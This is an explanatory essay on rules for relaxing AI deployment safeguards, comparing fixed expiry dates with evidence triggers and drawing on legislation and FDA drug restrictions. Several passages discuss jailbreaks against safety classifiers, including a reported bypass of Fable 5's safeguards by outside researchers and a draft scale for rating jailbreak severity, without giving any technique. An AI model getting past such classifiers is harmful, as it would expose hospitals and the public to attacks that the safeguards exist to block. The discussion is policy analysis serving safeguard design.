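# Relaxing AI safeguards: fixed dates versus accumulated evidence

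## What relaxing a safeguard means and what can trigger it

A deployment safeguard is any measure that limits what a released AI model does or who may use it. The companies that build the models impose some safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or restricting a model to approved customers. Governments impose others by law, such as export controls. Relaxing a safeguard means removing, narrowing or weakening it, for all users or for some of them. Most safeguards hinder useful work as well as harmful work, so the people who impose them usually expect to loosen them eventually. They can set a date in advance or wait until the evidence supports loosening. Legislatures and drug regulators faced the same choice long before AI companies did.

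### How a blocking classifier works

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is one example. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. One of Fable 5's main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the main model from answering when they detect a request for dangerous help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user then gets a notice and a less capable model handles the request.

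Dangerous and useful requests often look alike. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network, are everyday work for security professionals, but criminals do them too. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, help defenders more than attackers. Benign uses include debugging and patching.

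Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that come close to being harmful, so that fewer harmful ones get through by mistake. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests blocked as a result. A wide margin also keeps many jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a safeguard) from doing harm, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the line still doesn't reach anything dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

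A company can narrow such a margin in two ways. It can keep the classifier and move its blocking threshold, which blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. Or it can train a more accurate classifier, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes for an August update that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Users see fewer blocks either way, so a falling block rate alone is poor evidence of whether a model has become riskier.

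### Who gets the relaxation

Some relaxations apply to all users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that all users of the next version of the model are allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. That change and a more precise classifier reduce interventions per session in the company's coding product by about 60%.

Other relaxations, known as trusted access, weaken safeguards only for users whose identity and purpose the company has verified. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. The ordinary model refuses to write a working exploit for an already published flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live target. A third version, open to a few specialists under stronger verification, will run it. OpenAI expects to widen access as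 its checks on identity and authorisation improve. The relevant evidence here is about the user, and it can accumulate without anyone learning anything new about the model.

A developer can also relax a safeguard without changing any rule, by applying it unchanged to a more capable model. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 on tests of chemical and biological weapons risk. Anthropic judged that the new model still fell short of the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so it released the model with its existing safeguards. Anything that gets past those safeguards is now more useful to an attacker. Anthropic tested for the increase in capability before release, but under a rule that never requires new tests, a similar increase could go unnoticed.

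Drift can also lower a model's marginal risk until a safeguard is no longer needed, even if the model has not changed. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible, so it falls as those other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have counted as serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

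### Dates, findings and defaults

The best-known way to end a rule by date is the sunset clause, under which the rule expires unless someone acts to renew it. According to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, legislators usually include one because they want a chance to judge the law's merits again after a fixed period. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends such clauses for AI law and distinguishes a plain version, under which the law simply expires, from versions that schedule an evaluation and then a vote. A scheduled step-down relaxes a safeguard in stages, on dates announced in advance.

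An evidence trigger is a stated finding that somebody must make before a safeguard is relaxed. Anthropic used a loose one for its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic first previewed them, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

Each of these rules determines what starts the change, what happens to the safeguard by default if nobody makes a decision, and who bears the burden of proof. Under a sunset clause, a date starts the change, the safeguard ends by default, and anyone who wants to keep it must win the argument for it again. A scheduled step-down works the same way but relaxes the safeguard in stages. Under an evidence trigger, the safeguard stays by default, and anyone who wants to remove it must produce the finding that starts the change.

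Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that the default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, and that it matters a great deal because getting anything through a legislature takes so much effort. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent, and its opponents did not have to assemble a majority to repeal it.

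When a law has an expiry date, who must justify renewing it depends on whom the law restrains. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* favours sunsets because they force the executive to justify its powers again. But when a statute restrains AI companies, the people it protects must make the case for renewal, and the companies can wait for it to expire.

When relaxing a safeguard depends on evidence, doubt is a reason to keep the safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic placed a new Claude model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter protections than its earlier models had. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that the company could not rule out the model helping a novice build a far more destructive weapon. He said the protections could drop back to ASL-2 if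 further testing showed that the stricter standard was unnecessary.

Drug regulation has rules of every type. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can restrict a risky drug through a programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The table gives one example of each type of rule from each field. The company example of a sunset comes from software security.

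| | Sunset clause | Scheduled step-down | Evidence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | US assault weapons ban of 1994: lapsed after ten years | US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978: federal control of domestic routes ended in 1981, of fares in 1983 | EU AI Act: the European Commission may take a use off the high-risk list once it no longer poses a significant risk |
| Company rules | Google's Project Zero: secrecy about an unfixed software flaw ends after 90 days, barring a short extension | OpenAI: erotica in ChatGPT for verified adults from December 2025 (a single step, never taken) | Anthropic: return from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if tests show the stricter level is unnecessary |
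| Drug regulation | EU black triangle, the mark of extra monitoring on new medicines: ends after five years unless extended | US side-effect reports from drug makers: quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly | REMS for the antipsychotic clozapine: the FDA ended it in 2025 after finding it no longer necessary |

Announcements often leave out one of the three parts. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica had a date, as Fortune (2025) reported, but when December came the old restriction stayed in place by default because the company still had to launch the feature. OpenAI delayed the launch twice and then shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

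On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance, so nobody could yet tell whether the trigger had been met.

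Rules can also combine dates with evidence triggers. A rule might relax a safeguard when a test is met, but also set a backstop date on which the change takes effect even if the test has not been met. This prevents the safeguard from lasting forever just because no one runs the test. Some rules use information time, which measures progress by the number of events or uses observed rather than days elapsed. A popular model would reach a review due after ten million requests within days, while an obscure one might never reach it.

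A re-tightening trigger is a stated finding that restores a relaxed safeguard. The first weeks of Fable 5 show what can happen without one. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and three days after the model's general release it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

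The company maintained throughout that the marginal risk was negligible, because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with industry partners, which could provide that standard if governments adopt it.

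### Relaxing too early and relaxing too late

A rule for relaxing a safeguard can fail by loosening the safeguard while the danger is still there, or by keeping it after the danger has gone or shrunk.

Let p be the probability that the safeguard is still needed, L the loss from relaxing it if it is, and c the loss from keeping it for another period if it is not. Relaxing has the lower expected loss when pL < (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p < c/(c + L). If relaxing too early would do 999 times as much damage as a needless delay, the safeguard should stay until the probability that it is still needed falls below one in a thousand. If it would do only four times as much damage, the threshold is one in five. Much of the disagreement about particular safeguards is about L, which nobody can measure well for rare catastrophes.

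The formula also doesn't account for the two losses falling on different people. When a company relaxes a safeguard too early, the victims are mostly people who had no part in the decision. They could be a hospital whose systems an attacker locks or, at the extreme, a population exposed to an engineered pathogen. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

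Relaxing a safeguard too late hurts legitimate users first. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for beneficial life sciences research. Some of that research resembles weapons work in the lab. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Delay also harms patients who would have had a treatment sooner, though they will never know it. In computer security, delay can also reduce safety, because a defender blocked by a classifier may leave a vulnerability unfixed for an attacker who uses another tool.

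Companies feel the effects of keeping a safeguard too long more than those of relaxing it too early. Blocked customers complain or move to a competitor, while most of the harm from relaxing too early falls on people who aren't customers. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to lean toward relaxing safeguards early, and outsiders have a reason to care who has to prove what.

### Four questions behind the choice

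Whether a date or a finding makes the better trigger depends on four questions. The first is how much evidence is enough, given that serious misuse is rare and a quiet year may be luck. The second is what the evidence shows, since a record gathered while a safeguard was working may show little about what would happen without it. The third is what happens if nobody decides, because legislatures stall, companies have other priorities, and the default then takes effect. The fourth is how fast conditions change. A schedule and a test both rest on assumptions about the next model and the next incident, and the rule that does less damage when those assumptions fail may be the better one even if it performs worse when conditions are stable.

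## The case for fixed dates: expiry clauses and scheduled steps

In Federalist 26, written in 1787, Alexander Hamilton defended a rule in the draft US Constitution that army funding must expire within two years. He argued that legislators would have to debate every two years whether the country still needed an army, and then vote in front of their constituents. If the majority was going too far, the opposition could use the debate to warn the public.

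Gersen discusses this argument and asks why a later Congress wouldn't just repeal a bad law. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the First Congress, had answered this in a debate on import duties, arguing that without an end date the president or a single house could block a repeal. The House, the Senate and (unless Congress overrides a veto) the president must all agree to change a US law, so any one of them can block the repeal of a permanent law or the renewal of a temporary one.

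With an AI safeguard, this helps whoever finds the safeguard burdensome. The reason to accept it anyway is that legislators are writing rules for a technology they have barely seen in use, and such rules go out of date. Frazier gives the example of a US rule that requires truck drivers to place warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck, but a driverless truck has nobody to place them.

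The EU nearly made a larger mistake of the same kind, as Schrepel (2026) recounts in *Adaptive Regulation*. The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or law enforcement. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a single model could diagnose an illness, write a poem or produce software. The European Parliament had to add a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capability. Schrepel thinks it managed this only because the act was still a draft. Expiry dates would reopen a finished law to such changes at regular intervals. However, a date alone would not meet Schrepel's standard, which also considers whether anyone monitors how a rule is working and whether the law states what should prompt a revision.

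### Getting a cautious law passed

An end date also lowers the stakes of the first vote. Suppose a law costs an industry v every year, and the industry values each year's cost at δ times the previous year's, where δ is less than 1. A law that is never repealed costs v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ) in total. A law that lapses for good after k years costs a fraction 1 − δᵏ of that total. If δ is 0.9, a five-year law costs the industry about 41% as much as a permanent one, so the industry has less reason to fight it. Gersen uses the same sum for the benefits that a law brings to an interest group. In practice the gap is narrower, because legislatures often renew temporary laws and sometimes repeal permanent ones.

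Supporters of a temporary law have more work to do later, because they have to pass it again when it is about to expire, while supporters of a permanent law would only have to block a repeal, which is easier. Suppose a permanent safeguard takes 100 units of political effort to pass, and a temporary one takes 70 now and another 70 at its only renewal. For a three-year law, the temporary version takes less effort overall only if its supporters discount future effort by at least a quarter each year. For a ten-year law, 8% a year is enough. The temporary version also saves some effort between votes, because opponents have little reason to attack a law that will soon expire. Gersen concludes that neither form takes less effort in general.

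End dates may win over a law's opponents. Earlier research, cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), suggested that US bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. Underhill and Ayres tested the effect on individuals. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about one proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on the health of people covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme. Some versions had no end date, some had a plain one, and in others expiry depended on an evaluation. The laws leaned liberal, conservative or neither.

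The end dates did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws that had a sunset clause, but conservatives did not do the same for liberal laws. The participants were members of the public, and legislators who bargain over a bill may behave differently. Still, sponsors who offer an expiry date as a concession could give up a safeguard's permanence and get no extra votes in return.

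### What legislators learn before the deadline

Gersen's main argument is that legislators know at least as much about a problem when a law expires as they did when they passed it, so they are at least as likely to get the answer right. This matters most with newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a recent and vivid danger, which puts politicians under pressure to act. But people may also have underestimated the danger beforehand, in which case acting is correct. A temporary law lets politicians respond at once and settle the long-term policy after the alarm has faded. Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the normal choice for such risks.

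Gersen also expects temporary laws to make lobbyists more honest. An industry usually knows more than the legislators who regulate it, as AI companies do about their models. A lobbyist who will need the same legislators again in three years has a reason not to mislead them now.

Gersen's own case study doesn't support this very well. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers asked Congress to cover part of their losses from terrorism. They argued that terrorism was impossible to price, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, for which they had long records. Yet insurers had been asking for similar federal cover against natural disasters since the 1980s, a fact that received little attention at the hearings. Gersen calls this something of an embarrassment for that part of the theory.

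A temporary rule can also distort the evidence that legislators are waiting for. Companies rush to use a temporary benefit and put off expensive changes that a temporary duty would require. The benefit then looks more effective than it would be if it were permanent, and the duty less effective, so legislators may misjudge which laws to extend. For example, an AI company facing a two-year duty to verify its users might do the minimum and wait for the duty to expire, which would make the duty look useless at the review.

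In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The record of sunset reviews is mixed, and Gersen concedes that legislators can ignore good evidence even when a deadline brings it to their attention.

Part of the answer may lie in how legislators design the temporary period. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, treats the expiry date as one part of an experiment. Regulators try a new rule on a limited group for a fixed time, compare that group with people still under the old rule, and evaluate the results before extending the rule to everyone. The period should suit the pace of the industry but last long enough to produce meaningful results. Portland, Oregon, ran a pilot of this sort for Uber and Lyft in 2015. The city planned it for four months, extended it, and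 after about six months had recommendations for permanent rules, including on wheelchair access.

Ranchordás thinks regulators who go against the results should have to explain why. A US appeals court took a similar view in 1975. The Federal Power Commission had repeatedly extended an experimental programme of advance payments for gas without properly analysing how it had worked, and the court sent the case back for further evidence. A temporary regime without such discipline may be worse than none. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design damages both the quality of the evidence and the law.

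Ranchordás recommends experimental rules mainly for industries where rapid change is unlikely to cause great harm to health or safety, as long as companies meet adequate requirements. Ride services fit that description, as do many uses of AI, such as a shop's customer service chatbot. A classifier that blocks help with dangerous pathogens does not, because removing it as an experiment might cause harm that no review could undo. The information argument for expiry dates is therefore strongest where relaxing a safeguard too early would do little harm.

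### Utah's AI law and the SANDBOX Act

Utah gave one of the first US state laws about generative AI an unusually short term. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required businesses to tell consumers they were dealing with AI if the consumers asked, and members of licensed professions, such as doctors, to do so without being asked. Companies that broke consumer protection law could not use their chatbot as an excuse. The act also created a state office for AI policy and a "learning laboratory", in which companies could test products under agreements that temporarily eased particular rules.

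In its 2025 session, the legislature moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027. It also narrowed the duty to disclose AI use. Consumers now have to be told only if they clearly ask, and licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving medical advice. In the same session, the legislature passed rules for mental health chatbots, the first subject the new office had studied.

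This is close to what supporters of sunset clauses predict. Legislators revisited the law, kept most of it, relaxed one duty and added others where they had learned something. But Utah's legislature meets every year and might well have made the same changes without a deadline. It also had little evidence to review, because its session ended in early March 2025, only ten months after the law took effect. A good part of the review therefore consisted of postponing the expiry date, which gave legislators two more regular sessions to decide.

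Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox temporarily waives or modifies rules, or offers companies tailored guidance (Ranchordás, 2021, *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*). Under Cruz's bill, an AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a federal regulation that hinders its product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and explain how it would limit them. A waiver would last two years, or up to ten with renewals.

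Unlike Utah's expiry date, which ends a safeguard, the one in the SANDBOX Act would end a company's waiver from the ordinary rule. If nobody acts, the rule would apply again, so the company would have to make the case for renewal. Anyone who mainly fears relaxing safeguards too early should prefer this kind of expiry date.

The waivers would produce weaker evidence than a well-designed experiment, though. Companies would choose whether to apply, and those that did might differ from the rest in ways that affect safety. Companies with waivers would also have the motive Gersen describes to do as much as possible before the waivers ran out. After several renewals, a company would have customers who depend on the product, which would make another renewal harder to refuse.

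The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Steps on a schedule

A timetable for relaxing a safeguard lets people prepare. If hospitals know that a model good at finding software flaws will be available to everyone in six months, they can fix their systems first. The developer's customers can also plan around the date, and the developer will find it harder to put off an unwelcome decision.

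A fixed date helps people plan only if they also know what will happen after it. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) gives the example of US tax credits for wind power, which came up for renewal every three years, although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors could not tell whether a project would still qualify when it was finished, and this doubt slowed long-term investment. Frazier has the same worry about AI laws with vague renewal criteria, because companies would have to guess how far to adapt to a rule that might soon disappear. Ranchordás argues, however, that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society, and that this can make them more certain in the long run. In principle, a scheduled step-down avoids much of the difficulty because everyone knows in advance what will change on each date.

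Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 the canonical example of time as a policy instrument. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

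OpenAI staged the release without announcing these dates in advance, and it used each interval to look for misuse and work with outside researchers. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own replica of the full model, so by November OpenAI was withholding something that people could already get elsewhere.

The EU's label for new medicines has a time limit. Since 2013, drug companies have had to print an inverted black triangle on the leaflets of certain medicines, along with a request to report side effects. The label covers every medicine with a new active substance and some others, such as those that regulators approved on condition of further studies. It comes off after five years unless regulators extend it, for example because the company has yet to submit a required study.

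A fixed period works tolerably well here because the loss from relaxing too early, L in the earlier formula, is small. The triangle doesn't stop anyone from prescribing or taking the drug, and doctors can keep reporting side effects after it is removed. But five years is a crude measure of experience, since a common blood pressure drug might reach millions of people in that time and a drug for a rare disease only a few hundred.

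OpenAI's promise to allow erotica in ChatGPT from December 2025 had much less evidence to support it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the date on 14 October. He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users with mental health problems and now had better tools for protecting them. In December Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the feature would be delayed until the first quarter of 2026 because OpenAI first wanted to get better at estimating users' ages. OpenAI later delayed the feature again, then shelved the plan.

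So the December date had depended on a test that OpenAI had not yet passed, and users could not tell this from the date. The announcement did alert people who opposed the change, much as Hamilton hoped a vote on the army would. But it was no use for planning, because nothing obliged OpenAI to keep to the date. A company cannot write its timetable into law as a legislature can, so it has to bind itself some other way if it wants others to rely on it.

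### Protection that fades

None of these arguments explains why a safeguard should be loosened over time. The best reason is that a model's marginal risk falls as other models catch up. Once an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, or from an open-weights model that anyone can download and run, blocking the request does little to stop the attacker but still hinders legitimate users.

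Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks works this way. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find the technique.

The total determines the level, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. The only exception to adding up the scores is that a jailbreak is level zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, even when the technique is public, easy to use and effective against many targets.

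This is why the Log4Shell jailbreak falls to zero in Anthropic's example, even though the model behaves the same way. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to what Fable 5 may do. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Once many other models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it. Anthropic can therefore start allowing a request it used to block because another company has made progress.

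Commey models this decay mathematically for a developer deciding whether to release an AI system's weights. Withholding the weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A state agency or a criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on the system's outputs or use a foreign competitor's system. Most people who defend software, such as volunteers who maintain open-source projects, have fewer options. Withholding the weights could therefore delay defenders longer than attackers.

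Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of acquiring an adequate substitute at any moment, at a rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. They imply the following chances:

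| Time since the developer began withholding | Sophisticated attackers still without a substitute | Defenders still without a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

After two years, then, withholding the weights is more likely to hold back a defender than a sophisticated attacker. If the capability is equally useful to both, releasing the weights adds more to defenders' expected capability than to attackers'.

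Commey does not conclude that developers should release their models. The analysis also includes opportunistic attackers, people with few resources who would misuse a powerful model if it were easy to get. Their chance of finding a substitute may be close to zero, so a restriction could protect against them almost as well after three years as on the first day. The analysis counts it as a separate drawback that published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a company that relaxes a classifier on its own servers can restore it.

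The analysis compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each is best under some assumptions. Commey tested three sets of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and found that how often each policy was best depended strongly on the ranges allowed for those inputs.

Early access for defenders is the closest case to a scheduled step-down, and the model gives some support to a fixed date here. The head start works only if defenders use the AI system before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the release comes after τ years, the head start succeeds with probability μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2. With the baseline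 rate for attackers, a three-month head start succeeds about 35% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%. Delaying the release forever would raise that only to 68%. Almost all the benefit comes in the first year, so a developer could reasonably announce a release date at the start.

That result depends on several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that developers keep to the policy they announce, which OpenAI did not do with adult content. It assumes that each group has either an adequate substitute or none, although a real rival model might match one skill and lack another. It also assumes that the groups acquire substitutes independently and at steady rates, but a single powerful open-weight release could give all of them a substitute on the same day.

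### Measuring the decay instead of assuming it

People who prefer evidence triggers can accept that safeguards lose value and still reject fixed dates. If a safeguard protects less because other models have improved, a company can test those models and relax the safeguard when they reach the relevant level. Anthropic's scale already requires a comparison with the tools available at the time of the assessment. Commey suggests that a release review should estimate how long each group would take to find a substitute, how much capability the release would add, and how many people would gain access for the first time. For safeguards on open weights, the review should measure the misuse they deter separately from the legitimate work they obstruct.

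Commey's own mathematics supports this reply. If the rate of acquisition is constant, a group that still has no substitute after two years has the same expected wait as at the start. The falling percentages in the table are what an observer should believe without checking. If the observer checks and finds that attackers still have no substitute, the safeguard is worth as much as on the first day, so the two years are no reason to relax it. If the observer finds that attackers got a substitute early, there is no reason to wait for the scheduled date.

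But checks can miss models that aren't public. A stolen copy or a government's private system may stay hidden for years, and an estimate based on elapsed time may be the best available. Checking also takes effort, and the company with the most to gain from relaxing a safeguard will often run the tests.

If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival's model is just as helpful to attackers, its own model becomes part of the next company's baseline. Each company could then justify loosening further by citing the others, and every comparison would be accurate. A reviewer can limit this by asking what attackers could do if all the companies kept their safeguards, but this is harder to test than whether a rival's model will answer a particular request today.

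## The case for waiting for evidence: how drug regulators lift restrictions

Drug regulation is the longest practical test of evidence triggers. Trials cover a limited number of patients, so a regulator may restrict a risky drug at first and loosen the restrictions after seeing how it performs in ordinary use. The FDA did this twice within two weeks in June 2025, ending restrictions on clozapine that had lasted in one form or another for more than 35 years, and restrictions on a group of cancer treatments first marketed in 2017.

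### How a REMS starts and ends

Section 355-1 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, lets the FDA require such a strategy (a REMS) when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The strictest measures, called "elements to assure safe use", can require that doctors complete special training, that only certified pharmacies or hospitals supply the drug, that patients have a laboratory test before each supply, or that every patient joins a registry. The FDA can impose these measures only on a drug it would otherwise have to keep off the market. They must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly hinder patients' access, especially for people with life-threatening illnesses or those who live far from medical care.

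The company that sells the drug must then assess whether the programme is meeting its goals. The first assessment is due within 18 months, the next within three years and another in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more. After three years it may end the assessments if it determines that the drug's serious risks "have been adequately identified and assessed and are being adequately managed".

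That finding ends the reports but not the restrictions. The FDA lifts restrictions under a separate power, which lets it order changes at any time to keep the drug's benefits above its risks or to reduce the burden on the health care system. The company can also propose a change, and the FDA normally has 180 days to decide. The statute therefore sets dates for reviewing the evidence, but no restriction lapses because a date has passed.

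The statute also contains something close to a trigger for tightening restrictions again. The FDA can impose a REMS on a drug it approved without one if new safety information emerges, including from a new analysis of old data.

### Clozapine and the blood-test rule

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug.

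Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, the loss of almost all of a type of white blood cell that fights infection. A cluster of deaths in Finland in 1975 led several countries to withdraw the drug and delayed its approval in the United States until 1989 (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). The FDA then required weekly blood tests throughout treatment. Pharmacies could supply the drug only to registered patients with documented tests, and the manufacturer kept a list of people who had developed severe neutropenia and must never take clozapine again.

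The FDA relaxed the testing schedule for clozapine twice after consulting outside advisers. From 1998, patients could move to a test every two weeks after six months. From 2005, they could then move to monthly tests after a year. Someone who took the drug for ten years would need about 150 tests under the 2005 schedule, compared with 520 under the original one. Each patient's tests became less frequent on a fixed schedule, but the FDA had evidence about when the harm occurs.

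*Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) reports when cases occurred among 6,488 patients who started clozapine in the US veterans' health system between 1999 and 2023. The table gives the cases that researchers confirmed from medical records. A person-year is one patient treated for one year.

| Months since starting clozapine | Patients at start of period | Cases of severe neutropenia | Cases per 1,000 person-years |
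|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6,488 | 12 | 8.9 |
| 3–6 | 4,324 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 6–9 | 3,510 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 9–12 | 3,051 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–24 | 2,777 | 2 | 0.8–0.9 |
| 24–36 | 2,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 36–60 | 1,661 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60–96 | 1,058 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Over 96 | 639 | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 25 cases came in the first six months, but five came after more than two years. The apparent rise after the fifth year is based on only four patients, so it may be chance. Larger studies found the same early peak. PsychiatryOnline's *Clozapine Risks Drop Sharply Within Months, May Warrant Less Monitoring* (2024) describes a Finnish study of 62,000 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, about a quarter of whom took clozapine. The risk dropped steeply after the first year. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a national study, found only two cases of the most severe form in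 11,361 person-years of treatment beyond the second year.

### A programme the FDA could not enforce

By 2015 the makers of clozapine were running six registries. The FDA replaced them with a single REMS, which required about 50,000 doctors and 28,000 pharmacies to be certified. Doctors had to enrol each patient and submit the blood results, and pharmacies had to get authorisation every time they supplied the drug.

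The website soon ran into technical problems, and the FDA allowed pharmacies to supply clozapine without the checks. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not receive their medicine if the system required an up-to-date blood test. The FDA never enforced that requirement, though it enforced some of the others for a few years. In 2021 a new administrator took over the system, everyone had to enrol again, and patients again had trouble getting the drug. From November 2021 a pharmacy could supply clozapine to an outpatient without authorisation from the programme.

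By 2024 the manufacturers had submitted the seven assessment reports required by the statute's timetable, but the reports contained little usable evidence. According to Farchione's slides, the FDA could not tell from them how often patients developed severe neutropenia, what happened to those patients or whether doctors were doing the tests. After the 2021 changes, the manufacturers could not confirm the cases reported to them.

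According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency announced a full re-evaluation in September 2023 and turned to other sources of evidence. It funded a study by Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, worked with the veterans' health system on another and used Sentinel, its own system for analysing insurance claims and medical records.

### The evidence and the vote

The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), the briefing document for the agency's advisers, considered whether the risk had changed since 1989 and whether doctors still needed the programme to manage it.

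The risk had not changed. About 0.4% of the veterans developed severe neutropenia in their first year, compared with 1.3% on the 1989 label, but the FDA doubted that the lower figure applied to all patients. The Boston researchers matched 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. In the first six months, hospital admissions involving neutropenia were about 12 times as common on clozapine, though still rare, at 2.2 per 1,000 person-years. With so few admissions, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 1.6 to 94. Their published paper, *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators*, advises doctors to keep testing patients despite the end of the REMS.

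Medical practice had changed. Psychiatrists' exams now included questions about clozapine, and eight of the nine treatment guidelines that the FDA reviewed covered its use. But doctors were testing less often than they should. In the Boston study, new patients had a median of 2.1 tests a month in the first six months, about half the recommended number, and roughly a fifth had none. Even so, the FDA's studies found very few deaths or hospital admissions.

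The testing itself still mattered. Older studies found that 35% to 44% of patients who developed severe neutropenia without regular tests died. With regular tests, the figure was 6% or less. If 1% of 10,000 new patients develop the condition, 35 to 44 would die without regular tests and at most six with them. Some of the improvement may come from better treatment of infections since the 1970s. These figures also don't show how much the registry and paperwork added, because the FDA had never fully enforced them.

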